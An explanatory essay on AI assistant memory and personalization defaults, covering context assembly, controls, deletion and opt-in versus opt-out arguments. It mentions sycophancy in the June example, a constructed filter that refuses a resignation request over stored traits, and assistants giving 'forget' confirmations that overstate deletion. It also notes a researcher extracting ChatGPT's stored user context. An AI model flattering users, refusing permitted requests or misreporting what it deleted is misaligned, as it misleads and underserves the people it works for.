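# Safe Defaults and Opt-In Personalization in AI Assistants: Who Should Bear the Burden of Understanding the System

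## What an AI assistant knows about its user, and what the user would have to understand

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Early versions treated every conversation as new. Current ones keep information about their users and draw on it later, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. Personalization means changing answers according to what the system has stored or inferred about the user.

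The burden of understanding personalization could fall on users, who would have to learn the settings and read the notices, or on providers, who would build in limits and choose defaults for people who never look at the settings. Which is reasonable depends a good deal on how much users would have to understand.

### How one answer comes about

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a very large file of numbers used to take in text and produce a continuation. Talking to the model does not change the numbers, and the model retains nothing between messages. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, a developer's program by default sends the full conversation with each request. When a user sends a tenth message, the model therefore receives the first nine, its nine replies and the new one. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless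 Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a guide from a US law firm, describes this as the model "being handed its notes again and again".

The context is all the text the model receives when it answers. The user's latest message may be a small part of it, and much of the rest never appears on the user's screen.

The provider's own instructions usually come first. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps start every conversation with a text that supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour. Anthropic publishes one version of this text, which it uses in some chats without web search, but does not publish the others.

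The assistant also uses saved notes, which are short statements such as "the user lives in Seattle". The system writes them during one chat, either at the user's request or on its own, and inserts them into later chats.

The context may also hold a summary that no conversation visibly produced. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a background process that works through many past chats and composes an up-to-date account of the user. After a trip, for instance, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to a statement that the user went. (EU law has a term for automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as interests or health: profiling.)

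Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a 2025 post by a security researcher, describes the user information that the researcher got ChatGPT to print from its context. The output included dated notes, inferred preferences marked "Confidence=high", highlights of old topics, the user's own messages from about forty recent chats, and technical data such as screen size and the user's average message length. The researcher warns that the model may have invented some details, though two separate accounts gave similar results. OpenAI has since replaced that design.

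The system may also fetch passages from old chats or notes that seem relevant to the new question. One common method compares embeddings, which are numerical representations that help find texts with related meanings. In an example from Loomba and Leong, a request for dinner recommendations brings up an earlier note about a gluten allergy, even though the request doesn't mention gluten. The current conversation comes last in the context, ending with the new message.

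Memory is a feature that keeps information from earlier conversations and adds it to the context of later ones. It can do this through notes, background summaries or retrieved passages.

### Memory, training and the list of old chats

Users can easily confuse memory with training. Training sets the model's numbers from enormous quantities of text, and it changes the model for everybody. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, describes people who wasted weeks pasting information into ChatGPT in the hope of teaching it. Chats can still be used to train a later model, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms that the company trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Memory stores text about one person without changing the model's numbers, and it can affect that person's very next chat.

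The list of old chats in the sidebar is separate from memory and is there for the user to reread. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, contrasts this sprawling record of code, recipes and half-finished questions with memory, which is structured and which the system reuses across chats. A chat can stay in the list for years without affecting any later answer. A memory note can also remain after the chat it came from is gone.

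The settings follow these distinctions only loosely. ChatGPT has separate switches for memory and training. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, turning training off leaves saved chats in place. Turning memory off does not delete them either, and if the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from chats still in the history, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Google groups its controls differently, so what a user learns from one product can mislead them in another. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the "Keep activity" setting governs both whether chats go into the history and whether Google trains on them, while personalization from past chats has its own control.

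### A question in June

In this invented example, a user tells an assistant in March about a biopsy and the wait for its result. The user also asks how a divorce will affect the mortgage. In June the user opens a new chat and types only "Should I quit my job?" The model might receive the following.

| Part of the context | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions | General rules, today's date | The same, plus directions for using stored information |
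| Saved notes | None | "Is going through a divorce." "Had a biopsy in March, awaiting result." |
| Background summary | None | "Has had a stressful spring, worries about money, prefers gentle advice." |
| Retrieved passages | None | A few lines from March about lawyers' fees |
| Current conversation | "Should I quit my job?" | "Should I quit my job?" |

With memory off, the assistant has to write a reply that would suit anyone. It will probably cover savings, other offers and the reasons for leaving, and perhaps ask for details.

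With memory on, the assistant could give a much better reply. It might point out that health insurance can depend on the job, or that a change of income during a divorce needs a lawyer's advice. It could also give a worse reply. If the biopsy came back clear in April and the user never told the assistant, it could urge caution because of an illness the user does not have. Or it might tell a tired and worried person whatever its notes suggest that person would like to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user more than the facts warrant. In any of these cases, the reply may never mention March, so the user may mistake its caution for a judgement about the job.

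OpenAI's own demonstration shows the possible gain. Asked what to buy for underwater flash photography, ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but names a part that fits the user's camera when memory is on. *PSG-Agent* (2025), a research proposal for safety filters that take the user's personality into account, offers a closer parallel to the job question. In one of its worked cases, about a resignation, the stored profile describes an anxious user with high neuroticism and low conscientiousness, and the system refuses the request. According to the rationale, the same request could be permissible from someone with stable finances and lower neuroticism. The researchers constructed this case, so it isn't evidence of what commercial assistants do, but it shows that a few stored traits can be enough to change whether a request is refused.

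Notes like those in the table are realistic. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their data under EU law and donated it. For 35% of these users, the entries included health information, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to store it unless asked. One entry recorded a fear of failure "related to making major career decisions", and a note like that would be relevant to the question in June. The figures are approximate because another language model sorted the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. The participants were also regular users with at least 100 conversations each, and the entries come from ChatGPT's older system of saved notes.

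How much of the right-hand column gets filled in also depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude leaves health out of memory unless the user asks to include it. Whether a divorce counts as sensitive is less clear, because Anthropic's list of examples does not include it. Google states that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats when Memory is on.

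### Five things the user would need to know

To control the answer in June, the user would need to know what the system has stored, who decided to store it, when the system uses it, how it changes the answer, and how to remove it.

Users can sometimes see what an assistant has stored about them by opening a page. Claude's settings list every entry by topic. ChatGPT's newer memory offers a summary, but OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may omit details. If the summary doesn't mention a user's divorce, the divorce may still affect ChatGPT's responses.

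The system mostly decided what to store. Dash and colleagues found explicit user requests for only 4% of the entries. They searched for trigger words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed requests phrased differently, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

It is harder to tell when stored information is affecting a reply. ChatGPT does not check the user's history for every reply. When a reply does draw on that history, a list of sources may appear below it, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor. The effects can surprise even experts. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, describes uploading a photo of a dog and asking for a pelican costume. The resulting picture included the costume but also a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the name of Willison's home town. When Willison asked why, ChatGPT's explanation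 was partly that the town had come up in earlier chats. That sign was at least visible, whereas a user may see nothing unusual if stored information makes a piece of advice slightly more cautious.

This is also why the effect on the answer is the hardest of the five to know. The user sees one reply and would need to compare it with an unpersonalized one. In ChatGPT, the user can get one by setting a temporary chat to "Unpersonalized" before starting it and asking the same question again. But the user would first have to suspect that personalization had changed the answer. Replies also vary from one attempt to the next, so a single comparison proves little.

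How users remove remembered information also depends on the product. Google advises Gemini users to delete a chat to stop its use for personalization. In Claude, memory entries remain after the chat they came from is deleted, so the user has to delete them separately. ChatGPT users have to do the most work, deleting the saved memory, the original chat, and any copies in the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button makes references rarer but doesn't delete any of the sources. Even following the instructions may not be enough. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, found in July 2025 that deletion settings can behave unpredictably.

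A naive user here is someone who lacks a working understanding of what the assistant stores, when it uses that information and how that use changes its answers. The term is not a judgment of intelligence. Willison, who describes himself as a power user, was naive in this sense until the sign appeared.

### Defaults, choices, warnings and limits

Designers have several tools for dealing with users who lack this understanding. A **default** is the setting that applies if the user does nothing. A feature is **opt-out** if it is on unless the user turns it off, and **opt-in** if it is off unless the user turns it on. An **active choice** has no default, so the user must pick an option before going on. A **warning** is any notice meant to protect users by informing them, from a one-time disclosure to a message at the moment of risk. An **architectural limit** is a restriction built into the system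 that applies regardless of what the user knows or chooses, such as not storing a certain kind of data. Much will depend on the **passive user**, who never changes a setting.

Claude's memory, as Anthropic describes it, combines most of these. Memory itself is opt-out on personal plans. Health, religion, politics and similar topics are opt-in, and once a user turns them on, a notice appears each time the system saves something of that kind. The system does not save government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks it to. There is no active choice, because nothing forces the user to pick.

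Opt-in protects naive users who do nothing, since nothing is then stored, but deciding well whether to opt in requires the same understanding they lack. The first time Claude declines to save a sensitive topic, it shows a one-time notice that lets the user turn on saving for such topics. In the March example, the user may therefore have to decide in the middle of a conversation about a biopsy. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* offers a gluten allergy as a reason to say yes, because recipes can then take account of it. That is a fair example, but the same switch also covers beliefs and politics. A user might gladly turn it on for the recipes without considering that it applies to every later chat in which memory is on, including the June one about the job.

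Users who say no without understanding the choice also lose something, because the assistant's reply in June will leave out the insurance. Opt-in protects passive users much more than it protects people who click yes to get on with their conversation. Warnings have a similar weakness, since they help only people who take them in. Architectural limits work whether or not users understand the system, but they also restrict those who do understand it and want it to store more.

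Four positions have emerged on what to do about this. The first is to turn personalization on by default, because most people benefit from it, and to give users controls for inspecting, correcting and stopping it. The second is to leave it off until the user turns it on, so that no provider profiles someone just because they did nothing. The third is to tell people plainly what is happening, when it matters, and require them to choose. The fourth is to put certain data and certain uses off limits whatever the user chooses, because no setting or notice can protect a person who does not understand it.

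## Personalization on by default, with controls

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all turn memory on by default for most people with a personal account and let them turn it off. They justify the default mostly by its convenience, which is a large part of what people want from an assistant, even if it may seem less important than privacy.

### The case for leaving it on

The basic argument is that nobody should have to tell an assistant the same thing twice. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which announced the first version, gives two examples. A kindergarten teacher with 25 students prefers 50-minute lessons with follow-up activities, and ChatGPT drafts lesson plans that way from then on. A parent who once mentioned a toddler's love of jellyfish asks for a birthday card and gets a jellyfish in a party hat. Users could type these details again each time, but often they wouldn't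 think to. In the June example, the assistant could give better advice about the job because it knew about the divorce, which the user did not mention in June.

OpenAI argues against storing only what users ask the system to store, because people can't tell in advance which details will matter. A process that works through old chats in the background doesn't depend on that foresight. By OpenAI's account, the 2024 version of memory relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, and using it could feel like talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also became outdated. The audit by Dash and colleagues suggests that even the 2024 version stored a lot without being asked.

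The companies also expect the benefit to grow over time. Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on "ai systems that get to know you over your life". Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, predicts in The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) that people will look back on memory as a building block of general-purpose intelligence. If the benefit does grow, a user who starts with memory off loses months of accumulated help.

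In ChatGPT, the loss is smaller than it sounds, because ChatGPT can still build memories from old chats when a user turns memory on later. The people who lose most are those who never learn that the feature exists, and there would probably be many of them. The memory controls are under Settings, then Personalization, then Memory, and few people look there for something they haven't heard of.

In September 2026, OpenAI changed a default for people who connect medical records or Apple Health data to ChatGPT. Unless they change a setting, ChatGPT now uses newly connected data whenever it is relevant, without asking each time. It still asks before a sensitive step, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI came close to arguing from what most users want when it reported in its *ChatGPT release notes* that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use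 their data without asking each time. This is a fairly good argument because it rests on what people chose rather than what a company supposes they would like. But those users had already chosen to connect their health data, so they were probably keener than average. Nearly 30% may have preferred something else, and people like them now have to find the setting to change this.

Finally, the companies point to the exits. Users can turn memory off, delete entries or open a temporary chat, so the default binds nobody.

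This last argument is hard to reconcile with the one about hidden switches. People who don't visit the settings to turn memory on won't visit them to turn it off either. A defender of the default can accept this and still favour leaving memory on if most passive users gain from it and the others lose little. But then the case depends on those gains and losses, and the off switch strengthens it much less than the companies suggest.

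Memory also serves the companies' own interests. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in the US on its free plan and on Go, its low-cost subscription. If a user has ad personalization on, OpenAI can use past chats and memories to help select those ads, although advertisers see only aggregate results. (Google's privacy notice says it does not currently use Gemini chats to show ads.) Memory also makes an assistant harder to leave. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* acknowledges that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting", and announces tools for importing memories and whole chat histories from rivals. These interests don't refute the argument from convenience, but they make a company's choice of default weak evidence of what is good for its users.

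### How the default spread

ChatGPT has the longest record. "Europe" in the table means the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK and Switzerland. Plus and Pro are paid plans.

| Date | What OpenAI introduced | Who got it, and on what terms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Saved memories, as a test | A small share of free and Plus users |
| April 2024 | Saved memories | Plus users, except in Europe and Korea |
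| September 2024 | Saved memories, with a notice when they change | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users |
| April 2025 | Reference to all past chats | Plus and Pro users outside Europe, automatically if memory was on |
| May 2025 | Reference to past chats in Europe | Plus and Pro users, off by default |
| June 2025 | A lighter version that draws on recent chats | Free users, automatically if memory was on; in Europe, after a prompt to enable it |
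| May 2026 | A list of sources below personalized replies | All consumer plans |
| June 2026 | A new memory system built on "dreaming", the background synthesis of many chats | Plus and Pro users in the US first, then other plans and countries |

The word "memory" covered much more at the end of this period than at the start. Someone who left the setting on in 2024 had accepted, at most, a list of short notes that they could read and delete. In 2025 the same setting also covered their past chats. In 2026 OpenAI announced the new system through a notice in the product and let users return to the old list where that option was available. People who had opted out of memory stayed opted out in April 2025, which was fair to them. But passive users had never made a choice, and with each upgrade OpenAI treated their silence as agreement to a broader form of memory.

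When the feature reached free users, the technology site BGR reported that saved memories and chat history were on by default outside Europe. OpenAI does not list defaults by country on its current help page and says only that features and controls vary by plan, region and platform.

Google did much the same, with a longer delay in Europe. In August 2025, 9to5Google (2025), another technology site, reported that Gemini's new setting for past chats would be on by default, starting in selected countries and due in Europe some weeks later. In February 2026 the feature began to reach free users around the world, but 9to5Google (2026) reported that it was still delayed in Europe. When Google brought the setting to the UK, it also turned it on by default, "to help Gemini give you more relevant responses". Users can turn it off under Settings, Personal context and Memory.

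Claude's memory was opt-in when it first reached paying Pro and Max subscribers, who had to turn on two settings, according to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*. Anthropic extended memory to all users in March 2026, and a guide from Syracuse University describes both settings as on by default. Anthropic now lists memory as on by default for its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, with the switch under Settings > Memory.

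Workplaces are also moving toward personalization by default. In older organizations on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, memory is off by default for members, even if the owner has made it available. In most organizations created since October 31, 2026, it is on by default, except for people who had previously turned it off with the same account.

### What the companies leave off

The companies do not turn everything on, and the exceptions give some idea of what they think a default should depend on.

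OpenAI leaves its improved memory off in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated work unless an administrator makes it available. OpenAI warns these customers that the feature falls outside its business associate agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires before a vendor handles patients' records. It advises administrators to tell affected members, before enabling the feature, that they should not enter protected health information when using it.

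A nurse who uses ChatGPT at such a hospital therefore starts with improved memory off. The same nurse, at home in the US and asking about their own biopsy, would ordinarily start with memory on. A reasonable defence is that hospital staff enter facts about patients who haven't agreed to it, whereas people at home disclose their own. But the nurse understands the system equally well in both places, so the default seems to depend much more on the contract than on what the user can be expected to know.

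Some defaults do seem to match what people expect. OpenAI's Computer History, released for Macs in August 2026, records selected activity in other apps and websites so that ChatGPT can refer to it. It is off by default, requires memory to be on, and lets users choose which apps and sites to include. ChatGPT also doesn't receive a device's location until the user shares it. OpenAI probably judged that people expect an assistant to have what they typed into it, but not to know where they are or what they did in other programs.

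Anthropic leaves memory of sensitive topics, such as health, off until the user allows it. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that turning this setting on does not add sensitive details from earlier to memory. It also reports an objection to the notice that Claude shows whenever it saves something sensitive. David Gewirtz, a writer at ZDNET, argues that a person who is struggling and wants help may not find repeated warnings reassuring.

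Europe is harder to interpret. OpenAI launched chat-history memory there with the setting off, which at least shows that it could do so. The law presumably explains much of the caution, but the companies still chose different defaults. Google turned its version on in the UK, where OpenAI had left its own off. Google says it has kept the beta of Personal Intelligence, which also draws on connected services such as Gmail, out of the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

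An off-by-default setting, unlike withholding a feature altogether, leaves the feature available to people who want it. In *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone in the Czech Republic wrote that they wanted to move to a paid plan for the new memory but could not get it there. One complaint can't show how many Europeans felt the same way, but an off-by-default setting would have let this person turn the memory on.

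### How far the controls reach

Whether controls justify the default depends partly on how well they work. *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the controls in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Character.ai and Pi. The researchers went through each service themselves between November 19, 2024 and January 2, 2025, and recorded how users could access, edit, delete and share their data.

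They found that every platform arranged these controls differently, and that two problems arose that older websites mostly did not have. First, the system derives much of the data from what users type during the conversation, so there is no form where they can see what they are handing over. Second, users can often give instructions about their data in ordinary language, which is flexible but ambiguous.

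Suppose the user in the June example types "Forget about my divorce." They might want ChatGPT to stop bringing it up, to delete the saved note, or to delete the March conversation as well. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI advised users who wanted ChatGPT to forget something to "just tell it". But according to its current help page, typing a request not to use a piece of information or clicking "Don't mention this again" leaves the sources of that information in place. Deleting a saved memory also leaves any mention of it in past conversations. A user who gets a friendly confirmation could easily think that everything about the divorce has been deleted.

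The walkthrough has two limits here. The researchers were experienced with these products, so they could establish which controls existed but not whether ordinary users would find or understand them. Earlier work they cite, by Habib and colleagues, found that people struggled to locate the right settings page and to understand opt-out controls. The researchers also finished the walkthrough before ChatGPT began to draw on all past chats. The screens have changed since then, but "forget" is still ambiguous.

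The sources that ChatGPT has shown since May 2026 are a real improvement on what came before. A user can open the old chat that contributed to a reply, delete it, or mark it as not relevant. However, OpenAI admits that the list can be incomplete. If the March chat appears below the job advice, the user has good reason to think that it played a part, but they learn very little if it's missing.

Google states that Gemini will try to point to the connected sources it used, and 9to5Google suggests that users ask a follow-up, "Did you use any info from past chats". The reply may well identify the old chat, but it is much less likely to reveal how far the chat changed the advice, because that would require a comparison with what Gemini would have written without it.

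Deletion raises two separate questions, whether information can still affect answers and whether the company still holds it. ChatGPT's saved memories remain when a user deletes the chats they came from or turns off "Reference chat history", a switch in the older settings. Turning off the switch schedules only the other information drawn from past chats for deletion within 30 days. When a user deletes a saved memory, ChatGPT stops using it for personalization, but OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

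Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and users can delete it sooner. Neither deletion removes chats that human reviewers have examined, which Google keeps for up to three years. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to the outside firms that do some of the reviewing. The remaining copies might still concern a user who typed in a diagnosis, though they matter little to someone worried about biased advice.

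A temporary chat avoids most of this and is probably the best control for a single sensitive question. ChatGPT's temporary chats do not create or update memories. Since August 2026, users have been able to choose whether a temporary chat draws on existing memories, and by default it does not. Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and does not train on them. However, the user has to open a temporary chat at the outset, and conversations often turn personal halfway through. Saving a temporary chat in ChatGPT also turns it into a regular chat, which can add to memory.

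Even with the main memory switch off, OpenAI may still use limited context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations. Few people would object if they knew, but users would not guess this from the switch.

### An expert's objection

Simon Willison, the developer whose picture of a dog came back with an unrequested sign, objects to default memory for a different reason. He has spent years learning to get good results from language models, and he regards controlling the context as "the entire game". With the old saved notes, he could read what ChatGPT had recorded and delete whatever didn't help. When ChatGPT began to summarize his past chats on its own, he felt he had completely lost that control, and he did not want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect his work.

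Memory also affected Willison's research. He had been testing whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, and had to rerun the whole experiment after realizing that ChatGPT could tell from earlier chats that he was in Half Moon Bay. Memory can cause the same problem for the many users who ask an assistant for a fresh opinion. Someone who has complained about a colleague for weeks and then asks ChatGPT for a neutral view of a dispute may get an answer influenced by those complaints.

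The companies have some good replies, and Willison concedes two points to them. He thought ChatGPT's summary of him showed quite good taste in what it kept, which eased his worry that one silly conversation would affect everything. He also says the new memory is closer to how many users, perhaps most, already assumed ChatGPT worked. For them, turning memory on made a mistaken belief roughly true. That counts in favour of the default, although a person can correctly believe that an assistant remembers things without knowing when it uses them.

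Willison wanted memory that stayed within a project, a folder of related chats, so that an assistant could build up a history about woodworking without using it elsewhere. OpenAI released this as project-only memory in August 2025, three months after his post, and a year later let users switch existing unshared projects to it. An expert who wants a clean context can now use such a project or an unpersonalized temporary chat, or turn memory off.

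Even experts have to recheck how the controls work from time to time. In 2025 Willison worked out that archiving a chat would stop it from influencing later ones. OpenAI now tells users who want to remove information to clear it from archived chats too, which suggests that archiving no longer works, or at least that nobody should rely on it.

These tools largely resolve Willison's complaint, because he knows there is a context to control. They help the user in the June example much less. To keep the biopsy and the divorce out of the job advice, that user would have had to discuss them in a separate project or a temporary chat in March, before there was any sign they would matter.

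## Personalization off until the user turns it on

If memory had been off in March, the biopsy and the divorce would have stayed out of the job advice without that user having to plan ahead. Supporters of opt-in want this result for everyone who leaves the default setting unchanged, whether or not they know that memory exists.

### What the Stanford researchers ask for

Much of the reasoning comes from work on a related default, the use of chats for training. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The researchers want policymakers to require an opt-in for training. They also say developers should never enrol children by default, and should filter personal information,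 such as health data, out of chats unless told otherwise.

Anthropic used an opt-in for training until September 2025. The companies also leave training off by default for business accounts, so the customers with lawyers and IT departments to read the policies get the safer default. King and colleagues point out that this gives businesses more privacy than the public.

The researchers are more reserved about memory. They report that personalization was on by default in ChatGPT and in Microsoft's Copilot, and ask whether companies train on memories, share them between products or let people correct them, but they do not call for an opt-in. EU law comes closer to requiring one, because it obliges organizations to process by default only the personal data that each purpose requires. The case for opt-in memory therefore has to rely on an argument about training, not all of which applies to memory.

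### The argument step by step

The argument starts from a claim that is hard to dispute, that some users will never change the setting. King and colleagues add that people are especially unlikely to change a default when it controls data flows they can't see on the screen.

The next claim is that these users cannot judge the risk. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) quotes Jennifer King, the study's lead author, on someone who asks an assistant for heart-friendly dinner ideas. The system infers that this person has a health problem, the inference spreads through the company's other products, and ads for medication start to appear. King thinks it could even reach an insurer. The scenario is hypothetical, and the insurer is its most speculative part. But it shows why the risk is hard to judge, because the user thinks they have disclosed only a taste in food. Reading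 the policies would not help much, since even the Stanford team found it challenging to work through the 28 documents, six of them OpenAI's.

The argument depends on the provider being able to judge the risk. This is doubtful for training, since King and colleagues note that it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of any one piece of training data. It is much more plausible for memory, because a provider can run the June question thousands of times with and without the stored notes and compare the replies, which no user could realistically do.

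None of this shows that memory should be off by default. A provider that can judge the risk might judge it small and leave memory on for the good of passive users. The case for opt-in needs a further premise. One possibility is that wrongly leaving memory on does more damage than wrongly leaving it off, which is a question of fact. Another is that profiling people without their agreement wrongs them, whatever happens next. Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, makes a similar argument about accident law, that failing to take proper care with another person's interests wrongs that person even if no loss follows. On a view like this, a company that compiled notes on someone's health and marriage without asking could have wronged them even if the notes led to excellent job advice.

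Anyone who relies on the factual premise has to treat training and memory differently. Users who keep their chats out of training get answers that are almost as good, and deleting a chat doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. Memory gives users real help that they lose without it, and they can at least delete the notes it keeps. Someone could therefore agree with King and colleagues about training and still want memory on by default.

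### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The idea that the provider should carry the burden because it can do so cheaply has a long history in accident law. Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* aimed to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Posner (2005) explains in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* that, under this approach, the law should hold responsible the party that can avoid those costs most cheaply, known as the "cheapest cost avoider" or least-cost avoider.

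The provider should usually bear the burden of understanding how memory works. If ten million users each needed fifteen minutes to learn it, they would spend 2.5 million hours, and they would have to learn it again after a redesign like the one in June 2026. The provider's engineers already know most of it. But only the user can easily prevent some harms, because only the user knows, for example, that a biopsy came back clear or that a partner shares the account.

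Calabresi's rule identifies who should take precautions but doesn't specify which ones. Turning memory off is one option. The provider could also filter out health information, delete old notes, or check with the user before relying on an old diagnosis. The drawbacks of a precaution include the good advice users miss because of it. If filtering prevents most of the harm and keeps most of the benefit, the rule favours filtering over opt-in.

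An opt-in default differs from Calabresi's approach in another way. Calabresi would make the responsible party pay for accidents, which gives that party a reason to keep looking for better precautions. Under an opt-in default, a user who turns memory on and gets bad job advice still bears the loss.

Posner, a US federal judge and a critic of the book, also complains that Calabresi drew conclusions without studying how the law worked in practice. Calabresi asserted that workers' compensation had made an enormous difference to the rate of workplace accidents. Posner replies that it may have increased injuries by making workers less careful. Turning memory off by default could likewise make users less careful. Those who learn that it is off may speak more freely, although the company still holds their chats and may train on them.

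### Making the provider ask

The other idea from law and economics is the penalty default, which the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described in 1989. It is a default that the better-informed party will want to change, and to change it, that party has to raise the subject and disclose information. Lawmakers usually look instead for a default that most parties would have agreed to anyway.

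Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, gives an example from employment. Workers tend to overestimate their legal rights. If the law gives them job security by default, an employer who wants to be free to dismiss them has to buy that right from them, and in the bargaining they learn what protection they are giving up.

A provider gains little by explaining memory that is on by default, because users who do nothing are already enrolled. If memory is off by default, the provider has to ask each user to turn it on, which means at least telling them it exists. That alone would help people who have never opened the settings.

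But memory differs from employment in that an employer can't buy out a worker's job security without mentioning it, while a provider can get a user to agree to memory without mentioning the risks. The provider can describe the birthday cards and the lesson plans and leave out that a note about a biopsy might affect career advice. A penalty default forces the provider to explain memory, but the provider has an incentive to talk about the benefits. To get the risks across, a regulator would also have to specify what the request must contain, and King and colleagues themselves warn that longer disclosures are not a solution.

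Providers can also design the request to get the answer they want. In 2010 the US Federal Reserve barred banks from charging certain overdraft fees unless the customer had agreed to the service. One bank's form, which Sunstein quotes from research by the legal scholar Willis, labelled the yes option "Keep my account working the same" and the no option as a change to the account. Many customers said yes. AI companies already use similar wording. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues think is meant to make people feel guilty about refusing.

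An assistant has better opportunities than a bank to get users to opt in, because it can ask when memory looks most attractive, such as just after someone has typed out their gluten allergy for the third time. Supporters of opt-in can reply that regulators could require neutral wording and limit how often a provider asks. They can also point out that people who ignore even a slanted request stay protected, though that group shrinks if the assistant keeps asking.

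### A yes without understanding

The most fundamental objection is that consent means little when people don't understand what they are agreeing to. King and colleagues themselves write that users are unlikely to understand what they consent to when they let companies train on their chats. If so, asking them first will mostly produce uninformed agreement.

The law accepts this reasoning for children. Stanford HAI reports that Google planned to train on teenagers' data if they opted in, and objects that children cannot legally consent. An adult who has never heard of an AI assistant's context may understand its memory no better than a sixteen-year-old does, but the adult's consent is legally valid.

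A supporter of opt-in can concede all this and answer that the default is meant to leave personalization off for people who do nothing, rather than to ensure informed consent. It would still keep personalization off for them even if everyone who opted in did so without understanding the system. Uninformed agreement also seems no worse than a failure to object, which is what the companies rely on now.

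For people who agree without understanding, though, opt-in is worse in one respect, because it moves responsibility back to them and leaves them no better informed. Suppose the user follows the cautious advice in June, stays in the job, and later finds out about the biopsy note. If memory was on by default, the provider has to defend a decision it made on the user's behalf, but if the user clicked yes in March, the provider can point to the click.

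The best fix is probably to narrow what each consent covers. A user could agree to let the assistant remember dietary needs without letting it remember health information in general, and the provider could ask again when it changes what memory does. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to ask again each time it upgraded memory. Users would get more questions, though, and people who get many may stop reading them.

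### Who loses when memory is off

Opt-in may also favour people who need little help. Confident users will find the switch and get better answers. Someone who struggles to write, or who has to explain a complicated illness every time, might gain more from memory and be less likely to turn it on.

Sunstein quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who argues that well-off people can leave many decisions alone because others have already made them well, whereas for most poor people, "if they do nothing, they are on the wrong track." This is a good reason to design the default around people who do nothing, but both sides can use it, because it doesn't show whether memory should be on or off for them.

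The best reply in defense of opt-in is that users can more easily notice mistakes made with memory off. The assistant asks again about something the user explained last week, or gives a generic answer, and the user adds the missing fact. With memory on, an old note might make advice slightly too cautious, and the user may not notice. This isn't always true, since a user who wrongly assumes the assistant remembers their wheat allergy could get a recipe containing wheat. Even then, the user could spot the flour in the ingredients list.

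### One default, a choice, or a tailored default

Sunstein, a US legal scholar who has written widely on defaults, would decide the matter case by case. His 2012 essay compares one default for everybody, which he calls impersonal, with active choice and with defaults tailored to each person. The comparison depends on the effort of deciding and the harm from ending up with the wrong setting. Sunstein (2017), in *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)*, still treats the question as a form of cost-benefit analysis.

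| Approach | When Sunstein favours it | How memory fits |
|---|---|---|
| One default for everybody | The subject is confusing, people would rather not choose, and their needs are similar | Memory is confusing, but needs differ widely |
| Active choice | The subject is familiar, people want to choose, their needs differ, and the designer is ill-informed or untrustworthy | Needs differ and the provider has its own interests, but memory is unfamiliar |
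| Personalized default | Needs differ, and the designer is trustworthy and has accurate information | The provider needs personal data to set it |

If there has to be one default, Sunstein would generally pick what most people would choose if they were well informed, adjusted for how much they care. If 55% slightly prefer one default and 45% strongly prefer the other, the minority's preference should probably win. This weakens OpenAI's appeal to what most Health users had chosen, because the size of a majority doesn't show how strongly the others objected. The same reasoning could also weaken a case for opt-in, if most people felt mildly uneasy about memory and a minority depended on it.

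Requiring an active choice would overcome inertia, but it makes people decide about something many of them don't understand. Sunstein has also argued that forcing a choice on people who would rather not make one is itself paternalistic, and suggests letting them take a default instead. That may be considerate, but someone still has to decide what the default should be.

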